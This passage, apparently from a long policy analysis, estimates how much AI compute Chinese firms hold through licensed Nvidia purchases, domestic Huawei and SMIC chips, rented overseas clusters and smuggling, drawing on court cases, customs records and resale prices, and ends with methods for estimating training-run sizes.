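Deliveries were far below that. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed China sales of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report of 6 November, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July the news site The Information had reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use them for training and to give Chinese chips priority for inference.

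The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips come to only $4,000 each, while sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking over $100,000 per chip for complete H200 servers. Nvidia must have sold most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters, or not yet counted it as sold.

Reuters gave no total for chips that reached the mainland. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the ledger's total would grow by 100,000 H100e, or less than 4%. Releasing the Hong Kong stock would add 600,000 H100e and more than double the figure for legal purchases.

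On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's brief resignation, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The small number of H200s in China is poor evidence that American controls are constraining China, because Washington had licensed the sales and Beijing was mainly responsible for keeping the chips out. McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation became harder to defend when better chips were on offer and Beijing still held back 600,000 of them. Beijing's instructions to use Chinese chips for inference fit better with a policy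 of protecting Huawei and other domestic suppliers while relieving the worst shortages in training.

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card could give Chinese firms more compute than the H200 has so far. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. McGuire estimates that the H200 has nine times the processing power that the thresholds allow. Three million cards at that limit would be worth about 330,000 H100e, or more if BIS applies a looser limit to graphics cards. Reuters did not say how many cards had arrived.

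### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk bases its estimate for domestic chips on company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei accounts for 78% of the total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 much weaker chips, and eight other companies supply the rest. The conversion to H100e uses advertised speeds, which put a 910C at 77% of an H100. DeepSeek measured about 60%, and using that rate would lower the total by roughly 110,000 H100e.

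The unit counts are also in doubt. In July 2025 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had made 200,000 chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. Meeting that target would bring the two-year total to 600,000, about half of ChinaTalk's count, and put the domestic line near the bottom of its range. Four constraints determine how many chips China can make.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the machines that print the smallest circuits come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. Because the United States and its allies restrict such equipment, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot get past the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, according to McGuire. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, in 2020. The effect is visible in Huawei's plans, in which the two chips scheduled for 2026, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, have less processing power than their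 predecessor, the 910C. McGuire thinks SMIC may be struggling to make the 910C in quantity.

Yield is the fraction of dies on a wafer that work. Epoch AI cites reports of yields of 90% at TSMC and below 50% at SMIC for this generation, so SMIC needs at least 1.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of working dies. It has little spare capacity to run more wafers. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank who said SMIC was operating at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

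AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States restricted in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million would be enough for 750,000 chips. On these numbers, the shortage would leave more than half of the dies unused.

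**Dies from Taiwan.** Huawei did not depend on SMIC alone, because TSMC had made two to three million dies for it through intermediaries. Some were officially for the Chinese company Sophgo, but Epoch AI notes that engineers who took the chips apart found that they matched the Ascend 910B. All the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's ledger need about 1.9 million dies, with one in each 910B and two in each 910C. TSMC could have made all of these dies, a possibility McGuire also raises.

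If most of the dies came from Taiwan, the figures for domestic production mainly reflect a failure of enforcement in 2023 and 2024, and the controls on chipmaking tools may be working well. Huawei's output would then depend increasingly on SMIC as the stock of Taiwanese dies ran out.

McGuire's forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia, using a middle and a high case for Huawei. Even the middle case starts from the highest public estimate for 2025, 400,000 chips, which came from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The lowest, from the US Commerce Department, was 200,000.

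| Year | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In late 2025, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and McGuire expects it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In the middle case, Huawei's share drops to 1% in 2027.

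These are forecasts from December 2025, by an analyst who argues for keeping the controls. They also leave out other Chinese chip designers, which supply more than a fifth of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's ledger and have since released better products. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's chief executive called the company's Zhenwu V900, announced in September 2026, the most powerful AI chip in China. But even if adding the other companies doubled McGuire's high case for 2027, China would make only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

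Satellite images offer a check that does not rely on company statements. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's flagship AI campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. A single campus cannot establish national output, but Huawei would presumably supply its own flagship before most other customers.

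### Chips rented abroad

Chinese firms could rent chips because the controls apply to the movement of chips, and renting a chip does not move it. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad did not stop a Singaporean or Malaysian company from buying the chips and renting them to Chinese customers. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and needed to comply with the rules. The Diffusion Framework would have treated such leasing as a violation, but BIS never enforced it.

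BIS could have acted without the framework by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that BIS held back because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat to national security. The legality of some earlier rentals is now disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of past arrangements "significant but contestable".

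ChinaTalk estimated the rented total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from an assigned range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The unknowns were the sizes of known clusters that serve Chinese companies and a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. The median result, 1,026,000 H100e, therefore depends heavily on the choice of multiplier.

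The largest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle, an American cloud company, provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk could give only a range for it. ChinaTalk also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud, and includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. McGuire found no evidence of a Chinese-owned and Chinese-operated data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

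Other estimates are broadly consistent with ChinaTalk's. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, compared with 36% in ChinaTalk's ledger. IFP projected about one million H100e at the end of 2026, the same amount ChinaTalk estimated for about a year earlier, so at least one of them is wrong about the size or the growth of the market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates a ceiling on what Chinese firms could rent. It starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips owned by companies without a cloud business, chips sold to China and chips reserved for leading American developers. That leaves about nine million for rent, of which Chinese firms would be using 11% if they rent one million.

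Chinese developers' distance from the chips they rent abroad matters little during training, because the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre. ChinaTalk's reason for doubting that developers can use these chips for large training runs, the delay in sending data over long distances, is therefore weak. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Rented chips may therefore matter more to the quality of Chinese models than their 36% share of the ledger implies.

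### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. BIS sets the limit at 12 million TPP, which is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 chips for GPT-4.

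BIS counts data centres that work as a linked system together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. An operator also needs a licence to import chips for other customers and later switch them to a Chinese company. But a Chinese firm could apparently still rent several hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators, which would be of little use for a big training run but could be quite useful for inference.

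The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Oracle could use the exemption to send chips to Johor, but not to serve ByteDance above the limit.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance might be able to keep some of its foreign capacity, depending on how BIS interprets this exemption.

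The first reports after the rule describe warnings and pauses, not cancelled contracts. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to compute could lengthen development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. The suspended loan is better evidence than the warnings, because a company risks little by warning investors, while the lenders gave up business they had been pursuing.

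Nvidia went further than the rule required. According to ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. The halt also affects customers who have nothing to do with China. If Nvidia lifts the halt once it can check buyers, the early fall in shipments will overstate the rule's lasting effect.

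The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links a delay of GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to the rule and to American developers' efforts to block distillation. The report appeared on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect and long before the February deadline, so Z.ai can hardly have lost much rented compute by then unless its suppliers cut it off early.

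Start-ups would probably feel a shortage first. The Maybank analyst expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in data centres inside China, while Moonshot AI and MiniMax might have to rent computing power from these rivals.

### Movements that would signal failure

If the aim is a large American lead, the most useful measure is China's share of the world's compute, which can fall while its stock of chips grows. If the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for arithmetic capacity, it would rise from 20 million H100e to about 52 million by the end of 2026, and Chinese firms would need about 7.4 million to keep their 14% share.

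Chinese firms probably fell well short of a 14% share. McGuire's high case for Huawei in 2026 is worth at most 1.5 million H100e. Adding that and a generous 100,000 H200s would bring ChinaTalk's ledger to about 4.5 million. To reach 14%, smuggling, rental and the smaller Chinese chip companies would have to supply another 2.9 million in one year, about twice the ledger's combined total for smuggling and rental. A count showing China at 14% or more at the end of 2026 would be strong evidence that the controls were failing to limit compute.

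The separate lines would help to show where the failure lay.

| Line | Newest figure | Movement that would signal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong (6 November 2026); Nvidia's halt (17 November 2026) | The stored chips enter the mainland, or Nvidia resumes sales on that scale |
| Domestic chips | SMIC at 98% of capacity (25 November 2026); forecasts of Huawei's output (December 2025) | Huawei's output rises above 5% of Nvidia's, with dies from SMIC |
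| Rented chips | About 30% of Chinese firms' compute (25 November 2026) | Rental approaches 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 |
| Smuggled chips | More than 1.5 gigawatts, from Nanos and colleagues (4 December 2026) | Smuggling grows by as much as rental shrinks |

IFP made its rental projection of 2.8 million before the new rule. If the total stays near one million instead, the rule will have stopped the growth but left existing customers in place, perhaps because BIS granted many licences. A fall to a few hundred thousand would mean the rule had removed a large part of China's best compute.

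If the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, the evidence in the first row has the opposite meaning. The release of the Hong Kong stock would be a success, and Nvidia's halt looks like a failure. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. A sharp fall in that share would count against a policy with this aim, even if Chinese firms ended up with less compute.

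Estimates of rental and smuggling need to be considered together, because a developer who loses access to a rented cluster in Johor has a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so replacing all the rented compute in its ledger would take about 410,000 smuggled B200s.

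## Smuggling: court cases, market reports and customs records

Smuggling is the least certain item in ChinaTalk's tally. Its high estimate, 1,345,000 H100e, is seven times its low one because nobody counts smuggled chips directly. Analysts infer the total from criminal cases, reports about sellers inside China, and conflicting customs records.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers that Supermicro, a Californian company, builds with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send such servers to China without licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

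The US Department of Justice alleges that an unnamed firm, "Company-1", bought a total of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The only specific amount it alleges went to China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say that most of the other servers went there too, because Company-1 could not have stored or used so many.

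Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips in about three weeks, almost two thirds of Grunewald and Aird's yearly threshold of 25,000.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the scheme's size. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public. Supermicro is not a defendant. In August, Taiwan indicted nine more people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager,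 for allegedly helping to cover up illegal server exports to China (report quoted in Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that when a Commerce Department officer went to check on stored servers in December 2025, the real ones were already in China. The allegation is a reason to be careful about relying on clean inspections.

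### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the difference of 50,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 111,000 H100s, as alleged smuggling. But the catalogue would also omit chips in a warehouse, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not visited.

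The case drew wide attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that the Justice Department now led a criminal investigation. Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The departments promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but gave no figure for diverted chips.

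A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. Jensen Huang was once certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but on 1 December he mostly told lawmakers that he did not know or recall (CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026)).

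Since February 2025, Singapore's police have been investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that the police found insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The police also asked for records about Supermicro, a supplier, and complained that the company and the US authorities had given them little help. Without records from both ends of the route, "insufficient evidence" is weak support for Megaspeed's innocence. Malaysia is checking whether the chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported left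 the country (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)).

Reporters have since found restricted chips in China itself. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, then said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned chips that was found in Shanghai (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). This is good evidence that the Malaysian route exists, but it does not show where Megaspeed's 50,000 chips are.

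### How much the cases add up to

Epoch's database covers 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. The rows below are rounded.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing (H100e) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Investigations in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia |
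| Aperia | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore against four people and four companies |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,000 | Some prosecutions, some press reports only |
| Total | about 282,000 | |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the total, but no court has yet ruled on the size of either. The best-documented quantity is the 1,776 H100s in the much smaller Hao Global case, a figure supported by a plea deal.

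Even a conviction in the Aperia case would not prove that the chips reached China. The charges, listed in the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026), are for fraud and related offences. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors must prove that the buyers lied but do not have to establish where the servers ended up.

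The count will probably grow, because cases become public long after the chips move. In October 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged the owner of a technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, 2026). In November a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

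Public trade documents reveal much less smuggling than investigations do. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. The Supermicro indictment alone covers almost 190 times the value of those shipments.

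### Sellers and prices inside China

Selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise them and journalists can count the vendors. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Many sold dozens a month, and one vendor described a single order for 2,000. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in sales between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of that.

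In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, report finding 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. They calculate that the sellers' claimed stock would amount to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate, and several brokers may advertise the same servers. A large company that arranges its own imports has no reason to advertise, so the listings may also miss some chips.

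Resale prices measure how hard the chips are to get. Epoch puts them at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturers charge. In one deal, about 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, or about $51,000 each. In another, 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At double the price, a Chinese developer gets half as much compute for its money, so the controls can hurt even buyers who have no trouble finding a seller.

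By November 2026 the asking price for H200s had passed $100,000 per chip, so the price of smuggled compute seems to have roughly doubled in two years. That comparison is weakened because memory has become much more expensive worldwide, and because Beijing caused some of the scarcity itself by keeping licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

Rental prices also provide evidence against scarcity. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If every chip in China had been in heavy use, owners could have charged more. Perhaps many of the chips were in small or badly run data centres that could not attract the developers who needed them most.

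### Customs records that do not match

The exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment in their trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e.

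Trade records also differ for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, though that adds only a few percent. Malaysia might record Hong Kong as the destination of goods that continue to the mainland, where customs officers would record them as Malaysian. It might also leave out goods that only pass through its ports. But Chinese importers break no Chinese law by declaring the chips, while exporters have a reason to hide where the chips are going. Smuggling would therefore produce a gap in the same direction as the one Epoch found.

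Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2026, rely on a larger mismatch, in which China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They explain most of the mechanism. China records where goods were made, and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category includes ordinary office servers, which would produce the same mismatch if sent through a regional warehouse. The ratio of 75 is also less impressive than it looks, because such a ratio can become enormous when Taiwan's direct shipments are close to zero.

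Their evidence on unit values is better. The average server arriving in China through Malaysia or Indonesia has a declared value of $350,000 to $450,000. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server $500,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that about four in five were AI servers. Licensed chips probably explain little of this trade, since few H200s had reached the mainland and exporters must first send them to the United States for testing.

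SemiAnalysis estimates that the smuggling trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. The firm sells the detailed data behind its claims and has a commercial interest in presenting the smuggling as "undeniable". It has not published enough for others to check its estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China, or its belief that the largest flow comes through the United States.

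The findings on Malaysia and Taiwan should not be added together, because they may count some of the same servers. If Chinese customs always recorded the country of manufacture, Epoch's $3.8 billion would consist of servers made in Malaysia, and Taiwanese servers that passed through Malaysia would appear only in the SemiAnalysis figures. If officials apply the rule inconsistently, Epoch's figure may also include some of those Taiwanese servers.

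Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia are even weaker evidence of smuggling. They reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was building data centres at the time, some of them to rent legally to Chinese firms, and buyers were hurrying to import chips before the Diffusion Framework took effect.

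### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

In April 2026 Epoch combined the criminal cases with the market reports in a Monte Carlo simulation, the method that ChinaTalk used for rented chips. It worked as follows:

1. Epoch started with the alleged 282,000 H100e.
2. It reduced the weaker allegations. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applied a general accuracy discount, with a median of 80%.
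3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. The median was 25% and the range 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the top as 60%. Epoch chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it cites a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, where it cites 33%. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.
4. It made a second estimate from the resale market by multiplying the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It then raised the total to allow for the 18% or so of chips that it assumes bypass these vendors. This gave about 700,000 H100e.
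5. It averaged the two, with more weight on the criminal cases, and arrived at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined figure is closer to the resale estimate than the weights suggest because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is only justified if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. They share some evidence, including five cases that appear in both databases, so the range should probably be somewhat wider.

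A simplified version of the first three steps shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Taking the middle of each range in step 2 reduces the Supermicro figure to about 106,000 H100e and the Megaspeed figure to about 55,000. Adding the other cases brings the total to about 190,000, and multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves 152,000. The last step is to divide that by the detection rate. The percentages below assume a world total of 20 million H100e and 1.3 million H100e of other chips in China, roughly what Epoch's shares imply.

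| Detection rate | Smuggled chips (H100e) | Share of world compute | Share of compute inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 8% | 54% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 3% | 32% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 1% | 13% |

Changing the guess about the detection rate moves smuggling from a minor source of China's compute to its main one. The total also depends heavily on Megaspeed. At a 25% detection rate, it would be about 430,000 if Megaspeed's audit accounted for every chip and 790,000 if all 50,000 had gone to China.

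Using a single detection rate for all cases is also questionable. A rate of 25% implies that for every chip investigators know about, three more escaped notice. That is plausible for dealers who sell a few hundred chips, but Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in the region, and there cannot be three more as large. If investigators find 80% of the volume in very large schemes and 10% in small ones (invented figures), the total is about 390,000 H100e, well below Epoch's median but above the bottom of its range.

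Location checks could replace the guess with a measurement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, or timing a chip's responses to trusted servers, which shows the farthest it could be from them. If auditors checked 1,000 random chips sold in Southeast Asia and could not find 50 of them, the missing share would be between about 4% and 6%, a far narrower range than 10% to 80%. The main obstacle is BIS's small budget and outdated technology, so private companies would have to do much of the work.

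### Why CNAS and ChinaTalk are lower

CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 by modelling small lots from resellers and large orders by cloud companies. ChinaTalk started from that estimate to produce its own for 2025. The table's middle column combines the two estimates, as Epoch did for its comparison.

| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
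| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians of skewed estimates do not add up exactly.)

Epoch's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, mostly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved better chips. For 2024 it assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s. For 2025 it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, since the Supermicro indictment, the Financial Times and the reports on Megaspeed all point to large numbers of them.

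The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, Epoch borrowed CNAS's method for the resale market, and Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS model, commented on Epoch's. A mistaken assumption about how much each vendor sells would affect all three. The SemiAnalysis figure, roughly 750,000 chips by late 2026, comes from different data. Epoch's total for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, and another year at the 2025 rate would bring it to about 750,000. This match supports the order of magnitude, but the figures would differ under a slightly different assumption about power per chip.

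### Whether smuggling on this scale means failure

Enforcement has failed by Grunewald and Aird's threshold, since even the low end of Epoch's range for 2025, 110,000 chips, is more than four times that number.

Whether the policy has failed depends on its aim. If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, the total number smuggled hardly matters, because a few thousand chips, or even fewer, may be enough for military research. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its sample had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. That is direct evidence that the policy is failing to meet this aim, though the sample covered only 56 chips. If the aim is to keep Chinese engineers working on American technology, smuggled Nvidia chips serve it as well as licensed ones do.

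Smuggling 660,000 H100e into China is a serious but limited loss for the American lead in compute. That is about a third of the compute inside China, about 3% of the world's, and roughly what xAI, one American developer, had at the time. Based on an American total of 14 million H100e and ChinaTalk's figures for China's legal purchases and domestic chips, the United States would have about seven times as much compute as China, down from about ten times without smuggling. At the top of Epoch's range for smuggled compute, it would have less than five times as much. Many smuggled chips also arrive in lots of a few hundred, which are hard to combine for one large training run, although the Supermicro case involves much bigger orders.

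Smuggling also shows that the controls restrict something Chinese firms want. If Huawei's chips were good enough, or Nvidia's were easy to buy legally, few people would pay double for a smuggled H100. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Some smuggling is likely whether the controls work or fail, so analysts need to consider its volume and price together.

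| | Resale price falls | Resale price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled volume rises | Smuggling is getting easier, so enforcement is failing | Demand is growing faster than smugglers can supply, so the controls still hurt |
| Smuggled volume falls | Buyers have alternatives, such as Chinese chips, licensed imports or rental | Enforcement is getting stronger |

The evidence so far fits the top right. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, and prices also seem to have risen.

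The threshold for smuggling volume should rise with the world's stock of compute. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, smugglers would have had to bring in more than a million H100e that year, over twice the 2025 figure, to keep their share at about 3%. The $11 billion of trade that SemiAnalysis reports would buy roughly 600,000 H100e at the Supermicro price, if all of it were AI chips. That would be a record year for smuggling, but smuggled chips would still make up a smaller share of the world's compute. An annual flow above a million H100e would mean that smugglers were keeping pace with the American build-out.

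Prices would indicate that the controls are failing if the mark-up on Nvidia's newest chips fell from 50–100% to perhaps 10–20% (an illustrative range, close to an ordinary reseller's margin) while the volume of smuggled chips held steady or rose. A lower price alone would be weak evidence, since Beijing could cause one by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. Something similar may have happened in July 2025, when Washington's promise to license the H20 again seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips.

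## What is known about the size of Chinese and American training runs

Chip counts show how much compute Chinese developers have in total, but not how much any of them has used to train a single model. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest known runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish this number, so outsiders have to estimate it from the chips or from the model.

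### Estimating a run from outside

An analyst who knows the hardware can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that utilisation on the H800 is 15% to 35% during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

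An analyst can estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust that parameter.

DeepSeek published both kinds of figures for V3, its December 2024 model, which makes it a good test of the methods. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training used about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, enough for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That implies a utilisation of 33%, or 22% against the H800's higher speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both percentages are within Denain and Wu's range.

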